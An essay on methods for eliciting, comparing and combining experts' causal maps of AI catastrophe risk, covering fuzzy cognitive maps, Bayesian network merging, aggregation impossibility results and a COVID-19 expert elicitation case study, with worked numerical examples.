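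In the early 1990s, Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues found that people tended to confuse the greenhouse effect with the thinning of the ozone layer, and often named aerosol spray cans as a main cause of warming. A distance formula would record an extra arrow from spray cans to warming, but the interviews showed why people made that link. Knowing the reason is more useful to someone writing a leaflet, who needs to explain that warming and ozone loss are different problems.

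Zhang and Jetter rate both the preparation and the data collection for this approach as long. But it gives researchers a common standard for comparing all the interviews while letting interviewees speak freely, without a preset list of concepts.

Comparing people's maps with an expert diagram works best when specialists largely agree about the hazard, which they do not for AI catastrophe. If researchers used Cottier and Shah's diagram as the standard, Gillian Hadfield's route through a loss of trust in banks and courts would look like a misconception, as would a belief in sudden takeover if they used Hadfield's map instead. An influence diagram could still serve as a checklist for finding what each AI expert did not mention, as long as nobody treats it as the correct answer.

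### A second coder and a second map

The distance between two experts' maps should be larger than the distance between two coders' maps of the same expert. Otherwise, the apparent disagreement may come from the coding.

The two readers who mapped the same paper for Valentin Meyer produced maps that overlapped by 85 percent, which gives some idea of how large that error can be. If two experts' maps overlapped by the same amount, it would be hard to know whether the experts disagreed at all. The figure covers only the main links of one paper, so agreement between readers mapping a rambling interview could well be lower.

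Researchers who report coder agreement also need to explain what counts as agreement. Suppose two coders read an interview using a list of ten concepts, which allows 90 arrows. Each finds four arrows, but none of them match. The coders still agree about the 82 arrows that neither found, so their agreement is 91 percent if every possible arrow counts, but zero if only the arrows that at least one of them drew count.

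Even with perfect coding, an expert might draw a different map next month. The superforecasters' ratings changed a good deal in two months. Maps could be more stable, because an expert can forget a probability but remember the story behind it. Laukkanen argues that people's causal beliefs generally change slowly, partly because colleagues and institutions reinforce them. But an expert whose beliefs change slowly can still draw different maps if they remember different parts of those beliefs each time.

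Galavan did not test whether managers would produce the same map twice, arguing that such a test was inappropriate because he expected their views of what they could influence to change with time and experience. For the personality questionnaire in the same thesis, he cited a study in which 208 students took it twice, three months apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at between 0.75 and 0.83.

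His reason would justify skipping a retest after several years, but not one after two weeks, when few managers would have had an experience that changed their minds. Without a retest after a short interval, nobody can tell a real change of mind from the ordinary variation between one attempt and the next.

Langfield-Smith and Wirth's measure would suit a test in which each expert makes a map twice, since they also meant it for comparing one person's maps over time. If an expert's two maps were typically 0.10 apart, a distance of 0.12 between two experts would be weak evidence that they disagree, while 0.40 would be worth investigating. The second session should come before any major AI news, or the researchers should ask the experts what changed.

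## Averaging fuzzy cognitive maps

A government or an AI company may want one map that draws on all the experts' maps. Fuzzy cognitive maps are a popular choice for this because combining them takes only simple arithmetic. Bart Kosko introduced them in 1986, and *How to Combine Models?* (Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that more than 20,000 studies have used them.

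### Running a map

Suppose an expert believes that competition between AI developers reduces safety effort and causes accidents, that safety effort prevents accidents, and that accidents prompt more safety effort. With invented strengths, a table (or matrix) can hold the whole map, including the loop between safety effort and accidents:

| From | To competition | To safety effort | To accidents |
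|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Safety effort | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Accidents | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Each node also has a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). To update a node, the analyst multiplies the current value of every other node by the strength of its arrow to that node, adds up the results, and applies a function f that brings the total back into the range from 0 to 1:

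new value of node j = f(sum of [value of node i × strength of the arrow from i to j])

This expert drew no arrows to competition, so the analyst holds it at 1 to see what continued competition would do. The simplest f is a switch that gives 1 if the total is above 0 and 0 otherwise. If the other two nodes start at 0, the first totals are −0.8 for safety effort and 0.6 for accidents, so accidents switch on. This raises the next total for safety effort to −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1, so it switches on too. At the third step, the total for accidents is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so they switch off. At the fourth step, safety effort switches off because accidents are off, and the map is back where it started. It will repeat these four steps forever, which is called a limit cycle.

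Many analysts use a smooth curve instead, such as f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The same arrows then settle into a steady state, or fixed point:

| Step | Safety effort (switch) | Accidents (switch) | Safety effort (curve) | Accidents (curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

So the expert chose the nodes, arrows and strengths, but the analyst's choice of f determined whether the map shows recurring waves of accidents or a constant level of them. An expert who checks only the diagram would not see that choice.

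*A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes a third possibility, chaos, in which the values never settle or repeat. According to the review, a map with a smooth curve has only one steady state if the square root of the sum of the squared arrow strengths is below 4. For the curve used here, every map with fewer than 16 arrows meets this condition, since all strengths are between −1 and 1. Starting a small map with more accidents therefore doesn't change where it ends up. To get a different answer, the analyst has to hold a node at a fixed value or change an arrow.

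With competition held at 0 instead of 1, accidents settle at 0.40 rather than 0.57. These figures are not probabilities, and the steps do not correspond to months or years. Schuerkamp and colleagues explain that people can use such a map to compare interventions, but not to predict when something will happen or to get a precise percentage. This seriously limits its use for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. The map above supports little more than the claim that competition makes accidents more common.

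### Two experts who cancel out

To combine several maps, the analyst lists every node that appears on any of them, then adds rows and columns of zeros to each expert's matrix for the nodes that expert left out, so that all the matrices are the same size. The analyst then takes a weighted average of each cell across the matrices. The weights add up to 1 and may be equal or based on, for example, the experts' experience or test scores. The result is always another fuzzy cognitive map, because the average of numbers between −1 and 1 stays in that range and these maps are allowed to contain loops.

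Suppose a second expert agrees with every arrow above except the one from competition to safety effort. Like the author of Map 3 in the earlier comparison, this expert thinks racing makes companies more careful, and gives the arrow a strength of +0.8. With equal weights, −0.8 and +0.8 average to zero, and the arrow disappears. Running the maps with the smooth curve gives these results:

| Map | Competition held at | Safety effort | Accidents |
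|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 0 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| First expert | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Second expert | 1 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Average | 1 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The first expert expects competition to reduce safety effort a good deal, and the second expects competition to increase it. On the averaged map, competition has almost no effect on safety effort, which neither expert believes. A reader who saw only that map would have no reason to suspect that the experts disagreed, because the cell would look the same if both had written 0.

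With the switch, the averaged map goes through the same four-step cycle as the first expert's map, while the second expert's map settles at full safety effort and no accidents. Weighting the experts equally therefore doesn't guarantee an outcome halfway between those of their maps.

Unequal weights would restore the arrow, but its sign would then depend on which expert gets more weight. The arrow is −0.4 if the first expert gets three quarters of the weight and +0.4 if the second does. It is better to publish the spread of answers beside each average and mark every arrow on which experts chose opposite signs. Analysts can also run each expert's map separately before combining them, which takes almost no extra work once the matrices exist.

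Experts who write the same number may mean different things by it. *How Hazards Turn Into Disasters*, a study of emergency responders, distinguishes maps in which an arrow's strength reflects certainty that one thing causes another from maps that use strengths differently. Suppose one expert writes 0.3 because a link probably doesn't exist but would have a large effect if it did, and another writes 0.3 because the link certainly exists but has a small effect. Their average is also 0.3, but it describes neither view. The instructions must therefore define what the number means before experts draw their maps.

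### Zero can mean "no" or "never thought about it"

Suppose the second expert also has a node for regulation, with an arrow of 0.6 leading to it from accidents. The first expert has no such node, so the average is 0.3. That would be reasonable if the first expert had thought about regulation and decided that accidents don't lead to it. But the first expert may never have considered it, and might accept the arrow at once if somebody mentioned it.

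An example in Panda and Kosko's *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures* (2024) has the same problem. It combines three small maps with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An arrow that only the second expert drew, at full strength, ends up at 0.3. The first two experts both gave another arrow full strength, but it ends up at 0.7 because the third expert left out the node where it starts.

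The effect grows with the size of the group. If one of 20 experts sees a route to catastrophe that the others missed and gives its first arrow a strength of 0.8, the arrow's average strength is 0.04. Finding such routes is a main reason for letting experts draw their own maps, and averaging in this way can hide them.

Schuerkamp and colleagues describe a different average as the default in the field. It keeps every arrow that anyone drew, but averages its strength only over the maps that contain it. The regulation arrow would then stay at 0.6, and the lone expert's route at 0.8. But one person's mistake also stays at full strength. In their example, one of three participants believes that exercise makes people eat so much more that the extra eating outweighs the benefits. The combined map keeps that belief, and simulations based on the map can give wrong results.

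A compromise is to count a zero only when an expert's map includes both nodes. This helps with the regulation arrow, but an expert can include two nodes without thinking about the link between them. Going back to ask the experts about the arrows they didn't draw is more reliable. If two experts drew 30 arrows each and shared 15 of them, each would have only 15 new arrows to consider. They could accept an arrow, reject it, or say they don't know, and only a rejection would count as zero.

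### Dolphins without a shark

Before averaging experts' maps, Panda and Kosko try to account for what they call phantom nodes, which are causes that affect the system but are missing from an expert's map. They add a blank node to each map, and a computer adjusts the arrows to and from it until the map behaves like the real system.

Panda and Kosko tested it on a five-node map of how dolphins behave around a threat such as a shark. When the threat appears, the dolphins cluster and swim away, then tire, then rest until the threat returns and the cycle repeats. In one run with the threat missing from the map, the cycle disappears and every node switches off, which they interpret as the dolphins staying at rest.

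The three "experts" in the test were simulated. Each was a copy of the dolphin map with one node deleted (clustering, fatigue or the threat) and every remaining arrow exactly right. The computer ran the maps from 10,000 random starting points and trained each incomplete map on the first two steps of the resulting cycles. The combined map had the five original nodes and three phantom ones. In the run that Panda and Kosko show, it produced cycles close to the true ones, even though one of the three adjusted maps, run alone, got stuck at a fixed point.

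That is a neat demonstration, but every pair of nodes appeared together on at least one of the three maps, always with the correct arrows, which made the test easier. Averaging each arrow over the maps that contained both its nodes would have recovered the dolphin map exactly, without phantom nodes or training. The method would be more useful when every expert has overlooked the same cause, but the test did not cover that case.

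A map can also behave correctly even though its arrows are wrong. In the true map, swimming away reduces clustering, with a strength of −1. When clustering was the missing node, the computer estimated the arrow from swimming away to the phantom node at about +0.83. Panda and Kosko acknowledge that the method may not learn the exact node or arrows. They hope an expert can infer what is missing from the estimated arrows, but the expert could easily infer something else if the arrows have the wrong sign.

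For AI catastrophe, the larger obstacle is that training requires knowledge of how the real system behaves. Panda and Kosko mention that the target could instead be an outcome a user wants. That might help in designing a policy, but the computer would then search for whatever produces that outcome, not for a danger the experts forgot.

### What 220 people knew about pike

A better test would use real people and a subject that scientists understand well. In 2020, a team led by Payam Aminpour and Robert Arlinghaus published such a test about pike, a predatory fish. Neumann reports in *Neither fishing tales nor sailor's yarn* that about 220 anglers, fisheries managers and angling club managers identified what affects pike populations, such as nutrients, water plants, cormorants, fishing and water temperature. The researchers combined the participants' ideas mathematically and compared the result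 with the knowledge of 17 fisheries biologists.

The combined map matched the biologists' understanding almost exactly, and it improved as more people took part. But this depended on combining the maps within each type of participant first, and then combining the results across types. When the researchers used only one type, adding people made the result worse.

An invented example shows why the two stages matter. The biologists give the arrow from cormorants to pike a strength of −0.4. The sample has 180 anglers, who dislike cormorants and average −0.8, 20 fisheries managers, who average −0.1, and 20 club managers, who average −0.3. A single average over all 220 people is −0.69, because most of them are anglers. Averaging the three group figures gives −0.4, which matches the biologists only because the groups err in different directions. Grouping would not help if everyone blamed cormorants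 as much as the anglers do.

Averaging can't remove an error that a whole group shares, so adding more anglers might stop helping, but that alone doesn't explain why the result got worse. Neumann attributes the worsening to misconceptions and myths that build up as people in the same group talk to one another. MSUToday's *A model ecosystem fish story* similarly says that the biases of a single type of angler lead to an inaccurate answer.

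AI experts also talk mostly to people in their own circles, so the warning seems relevant to them, but how to group them is much less clear. Suppose 15 people who are worried about AI give the arrow from competition to safety effort a strength of −0.8, and five sceptics give it +0.8. Averaging all 20 strengths gives −0.4, but averaging within each camp first and then across the two camps gives zero. Grouping the same people by profession or employer could give another answer. The researchers in the pike study could see which approach came closer to the biologists' view.

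### No biologists for AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe has no equivalent of the 17 biologists. Pike populations have risen and fallen many times, and biologists have counted fish, measured lakes and revised their theories. AI catastrophe has no such record and, as with the mental-models approach, no agreed expert diagram to use as the standard. If the reference were 17 alignment researchers, a crowd would score well by sharing the researchers' assumptions, even if those assumptions were wrong.

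Schuerkamp and colleagues distinguish between physical systems, where researchers can measure how far a participant's map is from the truth, and systems that depend partly on people's beliefs and values, where they treat each map as a perspective. AI catastrophe doesn't fit neatly into either group. An expert can be wrong about whether a race between developers shortens safety testing, because that is a question of fact, but nobody can measure the whole system before any catastrophe happens.

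For systems without a measurable truth, Schuerkamp and colleagues suggest judging the combining rule by its properties. They compare keeping every arrow that anyone drew, only those that more than half the participants drew, and only those that everyone drew. All three rules keep any arrow that everyone drew, add none that nobody drew, and treat all participants alike, so these properties cannot be used to choose between them.

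Whether a combined map preserves feedback loops can depend on the rule for combining the experts' maps. Suppose one expert draws a loop between competition and accidents, another between accidents and safety effort, and a third between safety effort and competition. All three believe in feedback, but a rule that keeps only the arrows drawn by a majority would leave an empty map. Keeping every arrow preserves all three loops. That rule seems better for AI catastrophe, where an overlooked route is a bigger worry than a cluttered diagram, as long as the map shows how many people drew each arrow.

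Researchers could still test parts of a combined map. For example, they could check the arrow from competition to safety effort by comparing companies' model-testing times before and after a rival's launch. Successful tests would give some confidence in the early arrows but little evidence about the later ones.

Another option is to stop treating the map as a prediction. *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making* (Sarmiento, Cockcroft and colleagues, 2024) reviews 25 uses of these maps in health research in nine countries. The researchers used the maps to bring out people's views and inform discussion, and "not as predictive models". In northern Nigeria, for instance, more than 400 people produced 52 maps of what leads to short intervals between births, which helped the researchers and residents design materials for home visits. Some communities found it hard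 to assign strengths to the arrows. The reviewers found that simplified summary maps lost detail but made the most important links easier to discuss.

### Fuzzy maps of AI so far

No one seems to have published fuzzy maps drawn by experts on AI catastrophe. The closest example comes from Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, and language models drew most of it. The source was a 2023 newspaper essay on ChatGPT by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. (Kosko's first published fuzzy map was also based on a newspaper piece by Kissinger, about peace in the Middle East.)

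The models first listed the nouns in the essay, then kept those that could rise or fall, and then looked for sentences linking them, with a quotation to support each arrow. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 15 nodes and ChatGPT-4.1 produced 20. The researchers padded both matrices with zeros and averaged them with equal weights, which gave 24 nodes and 52 arrows. Although the models had the same essay and instructions, they shared only 11 nodes. Averaging halved the strength of any arrow involving one of the other 13 nodes, because only one model had included that node.

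Gemini's map went through a four-step cycle in which AI use spreads, brings risks and misinformation along with better education, and then spreads again without ethical leadership. The essay never describes this cycle, but Panda and colleagues argue that it follows from the links that the essay does describe. That may be true, but the nodes in the published cycle switch on and off, and a smooth curve might have produced a steady state from the same arrows, as in the competition example. The cycle they show for the averaged map has only two steps, alternating between human knowledge and human understanding.

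The researchers compared Gemini's map with one person's map of a single paragraph about AI hallucinations and misinformation. The person drew four nodes and five arrows, while Gemini found five nodes and six arrows. Both maps went through the same two-step cycle on the four nodes they shared. This is mildly encouraging, but one reader and one paragraph are a very small test, and neither Kissinger nor his co-authors checked the maps.

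The same three researchers applied the approach to great-power rivalry in *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026). Gemini 3.1 drew maps from overlapping parts of Graham Allison's essay on whether the United States and China are heading for war. When the researchers held the rising power's ambition and sense of entitlement "on", seven of eight maps led to some type of war. All eight maps came from one essay by one author, so their agreement does not show agreement among experts.

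Padding with zeros is also harder to justify here than with separate experts. An author has no reason to repeat every link in every part, but if Allison explains a link in only one of three parts, an equal average cuts it to a third of its strength.

Trying this with people who study AI risk would not take long. Schuerkamp and colleagues report that a facilitator can build a fuzzy map with one participant in under an hour, so mapping 20 experts would take about 20 hours, plus the time to ask them about each other's arrows.

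## Merging causal graphs and building one by discussion

Analysts can average fuzzy cognitive maps because those maps may contain loops. A Bayesian network may not, so an analyst who wants one network from several experts can't just combine all the arrows in their maps, because that could create a loop. Letting the experts vote on each arrow could create one too.

Suppose the nodes are a race between countries to build advanced AI (A), secrecy about the work (B), and distrust between governments (C).

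| Expert | Arrows | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First | A → B, B → C | Racing makes countries secretive, and secrecy breeds distrust |
| Second | B → C, C → A | Secrecy breeds distrust, and distrust drives the race |
| Third | C → A, A → B | Distrust drives the race, and racing makes countries secretive |

None of these maps has a loop, but merging them by majority vote creates one. Each arrow appears in two of the three maps, so the vote keeps all three arrows, which run from A to B to C and back to A. To calculate the probability of a race, the analyst would first need the probability of distrust, which depends on secrecy, which depends on the race. Keeping every arrow that anyone drew gives the same loop, and keeping only the arrows that everyone drew leaves an empty map.

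The loop may well be real, with each expert leaving out a different part of it. In that case the group knows more than any one member, but a Bayesian network with these three nodes cannot represent the loop.

### Four conditions that no rule can meet

One way to avoid voting on arrows would be to ignore them and average the experts' probabilities. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, show that this can fail to preserve beliefs that all the experts share. Suppose two experts agree that a race and a technical breakthrough are independent of each other. One gives each event a probability of 0.8, and the other gives each 0.2. Their probabilities that both events happen are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. But the average for each separate event is 0.5, so if the events were independent, both would happen with probability 0.25. The averaged figures therefore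 imply a connection between the race and the breakthrough that neither expert believes in.

For this reason, Bradley and colleagues want groups to settle the arrows first and the probabilities afterwards. They then ask for a rule that turns any set of maps into one, and propose four conditions:

- The rule works for any maps the experts might draw, as long as none has a loop.
- The combined map never has a loop.
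- Whether an arrow goes on the combined map depends only on who drew that arrow, and the rule doesn't favour including arrows over leaving them out.
- No expert's map automatically becomes the combined map every time.

They prove that with three or more nodes, no rule meets all four. Their proof relies on a more general theorem about combining yes-or-no judgments on claims that constrain one another. That theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's result that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

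For causal maps, the idea is fairly simple. Call a group of experts strong if an arrow goes on the combined map when they draw it and nobody else does. Because the rule treats including and leaving out alike, whenever the experts split into two sides, exactly one side is strong. (The ban on loops also ensures that a group that is strong for one arrow is strong for all of them.)

Now divide the experts into three groups. The first group draws B → C and C → A, the second draws C → A and A → B, and the third draws A → B and B → C. No expert has drawn a loop, but the three arrows together form one, so the rule has to reject at least one of them. If it rejects A → B, the first group, which is the only one that left out that arrow, has overruled everyone else and is therefore strong. The same reasoning applies to the other two arrows, so one of the three groups must be strong.

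The next step is to split a strong group in half and treat everyone else as the third group. One of the three must again be strong, and it can't be everyone else, so it must be one of the halves. Repeating this eventually leaves a single strong expert. If any group could outvote that expert, the expert could draw A → B while the group drew B → A. Both arrows would go on the map and form another loop. So that expert always wins, which breaks the fourth condition.

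### What each way out costs

A group can still give up one of the theorem's conditions. If the experts agree on the order of events and draw arrows only from earlier events to later ones, no vote can produce a loop. In the example, the analyst could date the nodes, so that a race in 2027 leads to secrecy in 2028, which leads to distrust in 2029, which leads to a fiercer race in 2030. The map could keep all three arrows without forming a loop. This seems the most natural solution for AI, although a map covering many years would need a copy of each node for every period.

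Another option is to require more than a simple majority. Bradley and colleagues show that a map with m nodes can never contain a loop if each arrow needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the experts. A loop has at most m arrows, so if fewer than 1/m of the experts left out each one, at least one expert must have drawn the whole loop. This is impossible because no expert's own map contains a loop. With three nodes, an arrow needs more than two thirds of the votes. Valentin Meyer's software produced a map of Joseph Carlsmith's argument with 23 nodes. For a map of that size, an arrow would need the votes of all 20 experts in a group of 20.

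Few arrows would pass such a vote. Losing arrows also affects the probabilities, because a Bayesian network treats nodes with no connecting path as independent. Even if 19 of the 20 experts thought that racing shortens safety testing, the network could treat the two as unrelated.

The group could also vote on one arrow at a time and rule out any arrow that would complete a loop. In the example, A → B and B → C pass, which rules out C → A. But starting with a different arrow gives a different map, so whoever sets the order can influence the result. It is more even-handed to choose the loop-free map with the fewest total differences from the experts' maps. In the example, this produces a three-way tie between the experts' own maps, each of which has four differences in total from the other two.

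Voting arrow by arrow can also lose a claim that every expert accepts. Suppose five experts all think that racing leads to catastrophe, but each thinks it does so by a different route, such as short testing or the theft of AI models. Every arrow gets one vote out of five, so the majority map is empty. Bradley and colleagues raise this problem but don't offer a solution. It is serious for AI because safety experts described a wide variety of routes in the interviews.

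Finally, the group could let one trusted expert draw the map and combine only the experts' probabilities. Each expert's weight could then vary from node to node, with political scientists counting for more on the race and machine learning researchers on whether testing catches misalignment. But some experts would have to supply probabilities for arrows they don't believe in. The third expert above, for example, has no arrow from secrecy to distrust. That expert might still say distrust is likely if countries are secretive, because on their map secrecy is a sign of a race and the race is a sign of distrust. But if asked what would happen if somebody *made* the countries secretive, the same expert would say distrust would be no more likely than before. The expert could also pretend to accept the group's map and answer on that basis, though Bradley and colleagues are unsure how to work out such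 an answer from the expert's own network.

### Merging only the maps that fit

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, instead merge maps only if they are compatible. In their models, every node that has causes on the map has an equation that gives its value from those causes. Two models are compatible if, for each such node they share, one model describes the node's causes in at least as much detail as the other, and both give the node the same value whenever the other shared nodes have the same values. The merged model takes each shared node's arrows and equation from whichever model describes its causes in more detail.

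Maps 1 and 2 from the earlier comparison differ only in that Map 2 puts a misaligned system between short testing and catastrophe. If catastrophe happens in both models exactly when testing is short, the models are compatible, and merging them gives Map 2's longer chain.

If the author of Map 1 instead adds a step for terrorists who get help from an untested system, each expert has a step that the other lacks, and the models are no longer compatible. This test of compatibility is rather strict, since both routes could be real and each expert might accept the other's on hearing it.

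Merging compatible models never creates a loop, and it preserves the causal paths in each. It also lets a policymaker try out combinations of actions that no single expert's model could represent. If one model includes export controls and another includes safety audits, the policymaker can use the merged model to examine the effect of using both.

Alrajeh and colleagues also define a looser kind of compatibility for experts who name different causes of the same thing. Their example merges two accounts of how prisoners become radicalised, one about a prison in Pennsylvania and the other about prisons in Texas. The accounts give different causes for prison disorder, such as lax management in one and rapid growth in the number of inmates in the other. The merged model includes both sets of causes but leaves the effects of some combinations undefined because neither expert considered them. Similarly,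 if two experts each saw a different direct cause of an AI catastrophe, their merged map might show both causes but not what would happen if both occurred at once.

If the models still conflict, the analyst can split them up and merge the parts that agree. Splitting them can also help divide the work between specialists. In the inquiries after the 2007 death of a British child known as Baby P, each expert knew about only one area, such as policing, medicine or the courts. A map of an AI catastrophe could have one part on how training goes wrong and another on how governments respond. The parts have to follow one another in causal order, so the Baby P case needed two separate parts for social services, which acted both before and after the court hearing.

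### How much to trust each expert

Models that don't merge remain as rivals, and the policymaker gives each a probability. Alrajeh and colleagues illustrate this with three experts on famine. The first thinks political conflict causes famine only by damaging crops. The second thinks conflict causes famine directly. The third agrees with the second and adds government corruption as a cause of conflict. The second and third experts' models are compatible, so they merge into the third's.

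The policymaker's confidence that each expert is right is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Treating these as independent gives a probability for each possible combination. The first expert can't be right together with either of the others, so those combinations drop out, and the remaining four are scaled up so that they add to 1:

| Who is right | Calculation | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
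| Only the first | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only the second | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only the third | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| The second and third | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

To judge an intervention, the policymaker adds up the probabilities of the models in which it works. A campaign against corruption can help only in the last two rows, so its chance of working is at most about 0.54.

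The calculation leaves out the possibility that all three experts are wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 before scaling. If included, it would make up about 18 percent of the total, which is too much to ignore for an unprecedented catastrophe. The calculation also treats the experts as independent, which is doubtful for AI, where many have read the same papers and worked with the same people.

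Alrajeh and colleagues say that their method meets all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except the part that forbids a bias towards leaving arrows out, which they consider unreasonable. This is a little generous, because the first condition requires one map from any set of experts, and their method produces one only if the experts' maps are compatible. No two of the three experts in the loop example have compatible maps. If the policymaker trusts them equally, the method produces three separate maps, each with a probability of one third. That is more sensible than a loop, but it doesn't merge the maps.

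### Thirty-five specialists on Zoom

A group can also build a single map through discussion, rather than merging finished ones. In early 2020, a team of modellers in Australia tried this to map how COVID-19 develops inside the body, when there was little reliable data and the research was changing every week. *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* (Mascaro, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 35 medical experts spent a total of 126 hours in meetings, or about 3.6 hours each. *Causal knowledge engineering* (Mascaro, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and what the team learned from it.

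Most of the work took place between March and July 2020. Australia had few cases, so doctors there had time to help, but many had little experience of treating the disease. They mainly interpreted the new research using what they already knew about lungs, blood vessels and infections.

A typical workshop had three to eight experts and lasted two to four hours. The modellers chose the first and last nodes with help from a medical adviser. In the map of the respiratory system, the first node was the virus entering the upper throat and the last was the failure of several organs. The experts then worked inwards from both ends, suggesting causes and effects, while a modeller led the discussion and drew the map. The numbers in the map were rough and were used to check that it behaved sensibly, because the team expected to get better ones from patient data later.

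After the workshops, the modellers went through the maps in one-on-one meetings with some of the same experts and with new ones. In these meetings, experts could disagree without the pressure of a group, where they might agree out of politeness or to save time. *Bridging the gaps in test interpretation of SARS-CoV-2 through Bayesian network modelling*, a 2021 paper from the same project, describes a similar process for a map of COVID-19 testing, ending with a second workshop to check the result.

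### Settling an argument about an arrow

Many of the questions about arrows concerned how much detail the map needed, not whether the causal links were real. If one node seemed to affect another both directly and through a third, the modellers asked the experts whether the map needed the direct arrow, the longer path or both. They often dropped one.

Sometimes an arrow could reasonably point either way. For example, a weak heart can leave the body short of oxygen, and a shortage of oxygen can weaken the heart. The team chose the direction that contributed more to the final outcome, from the heart to the oxygen shortage, and advises noting the reverse effect beside the arrow if it matters. A voting rule would also prevent loops, but with this method the experts know which effects they are leaving out.

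The modellers also looked for nodes with many incoming arrows, which they took as a sign that nobody understood the mechanism well. One such node covered both organs that were working badly and organs that had failed. Splitting it in two made the causes of each clearer.

The experts largely agreed about what was known, except on the immune system, where they still had several plausible but conflicting accounts after discussion. The team kept multiple draft maps of the immune response rather than force a compromise. The team published three of the project's seven maps, and experts checked a fourth.

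When the modellers tried to supply more of the structure themselves, it generally went badly. They began with a map based on their earlier work on pneumonia, but in some workshops the experts rejected nearly everything except the first and last nodes. A survey with 95 questions worked poorly because many experts disagreed with its assumptions. The modellers also prepared a timeline of the immune response and checked it with one expert, but had to abandon it early in the workshop. These failures are a good argument for letting experts help build the structure, especially on a subject where even the modellers don't know what the map should include.

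In hindsight, Mascaro and colleagues would write down specific uses for the maps at the start, such as helping a doctor judge a patient's risk. They also learned to word nodes so that an arrow means "makes more likely", because the experts consistently read arrows that way. For example, "poor blood flow" is a better label than "blood flow". They still prefer to meet online, because it made it easier to recruit experts and hold shorter, more frequent sessions. They want a more rigorous group procedure that other teams could repeat, and members of the team were working on one. They don't recommend the whole process for small projects.

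A similar project on AI catastrophe would probably need at least as much time. The COVID-19 experts could borrow a lot from other diseases, and patients were already providing evidence. Much of an AI map would be more like the immune system, with several serious accounts and little basis for choosing between them. The eight weeks of discussion between the worried and sceptical camps suggest that talking won't bring everyone to one view. It should work better for finding routes that someone forgot or arrows that two people interpret differently.

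The person leading the discussion may also shape what the group agrees on. In the COVID-19 project, a modeller chose what to ask and drew the answers, and the lead modeller made the final decision on what to include. A good check would be to give the same question to a second group with a different modeller and see whether it produces a similar map.

### Several maps instead of one

The 22 experts at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* largely expected the field to need several models. One reason is that different decisions need different kinds of model. A regulator checking whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold needs a model that is clear near that threshold, while a company choosing between safety measures needs one that shows how each measure works. The other reason is that the right structure for a model is uncertain. If models built on different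 assumptions give similar answers, we have more reason to trust those answers, and if they don't, the difference shows which assumptions matter.

But different kinds of model can be hard to compare. Some modellers use fault trees, while others use Bayesian networks or event trees, which work forward from a first event. Models can also estimate different quantities. For example, Murray and colleagues' method estimates the annual damage from AI-assisted attacks in money, while another method in the workshop report estimates the probability that a threat crosses a threshold, so their results can't be compared directly. Shared building blocks would help. Cybersecurity already has a standard catalogue of the steps in an attack, but there is nothing similar for loss of control over AI.

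The report suggests averaging the results of several models, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well, and the report points out that catastrophic AI risks have no record of outcomes to test models against. A more practical suggestion is to compare how the models rank possible safety measures, because two models can give different estimates of the total risk and still rank the same measure first.

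To test a measure across separate maps, an analyst describes it precisely, asks each expert which nodes or arrows it would change and by how much, and then recalculates each map. Where possible, the experts should decide how the measure changes their own maps, because the same law might affect the first step in one expert's map and the last step in another's.

Two experts from the beginning of the report both put the risk at 10 percent. The first saw a single chain and multiplied the chances that developers build a very capable system (0.8), that it is misaligned (0.5), and that nobody stops it in time (0.25). The second saw one route through misalignment and another through deliberate misuse, and in this example both routes require a very capable system. A third expert accepts the single chain but thinks that a legal limit on such systems would lead some developers to work in secret. By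 this expert's estimate, the limit would halve the chance that anyone builds one but raise the chance that nobody stops it in time from 0.25 to 0.6.

| Measure | Single chain | Two routes | Single chain with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Research that halves the chance of misalignment | 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.05 |
| Security that halves the risk from the misuse route | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
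| A limit that halves the chance of building the system | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.12 |

The research reduces the risk on all three maps, so a government could support it without deciding who is right. The limit does at least as well as the research on the first two maps but increases the risk on the third. Its average across the maps is about 0.074, which looks like a clear improvement but hides one expert's warning that it would backfire. Keeping the maps separate also shows that the next question to investigate is whether developers would go into hiding.

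Some of the agreement in the table is weaker than it looks. The security measure has no effect in two of the maps only because those experts left out misuse, which may never have occurred to them. The table also omits cost and assumes the research, the security measure and the limit would each achieve the halving their supporters hope for.

The maps can also agree because they all leave out the same thing. None of the three includes the route Gillian Hadfield described, in which people lose trust in banks and courts that rely on AI. Alignment research looks helpful on every map, but that is no evidence that it would help if the catastrophe came by Hadfield's route.
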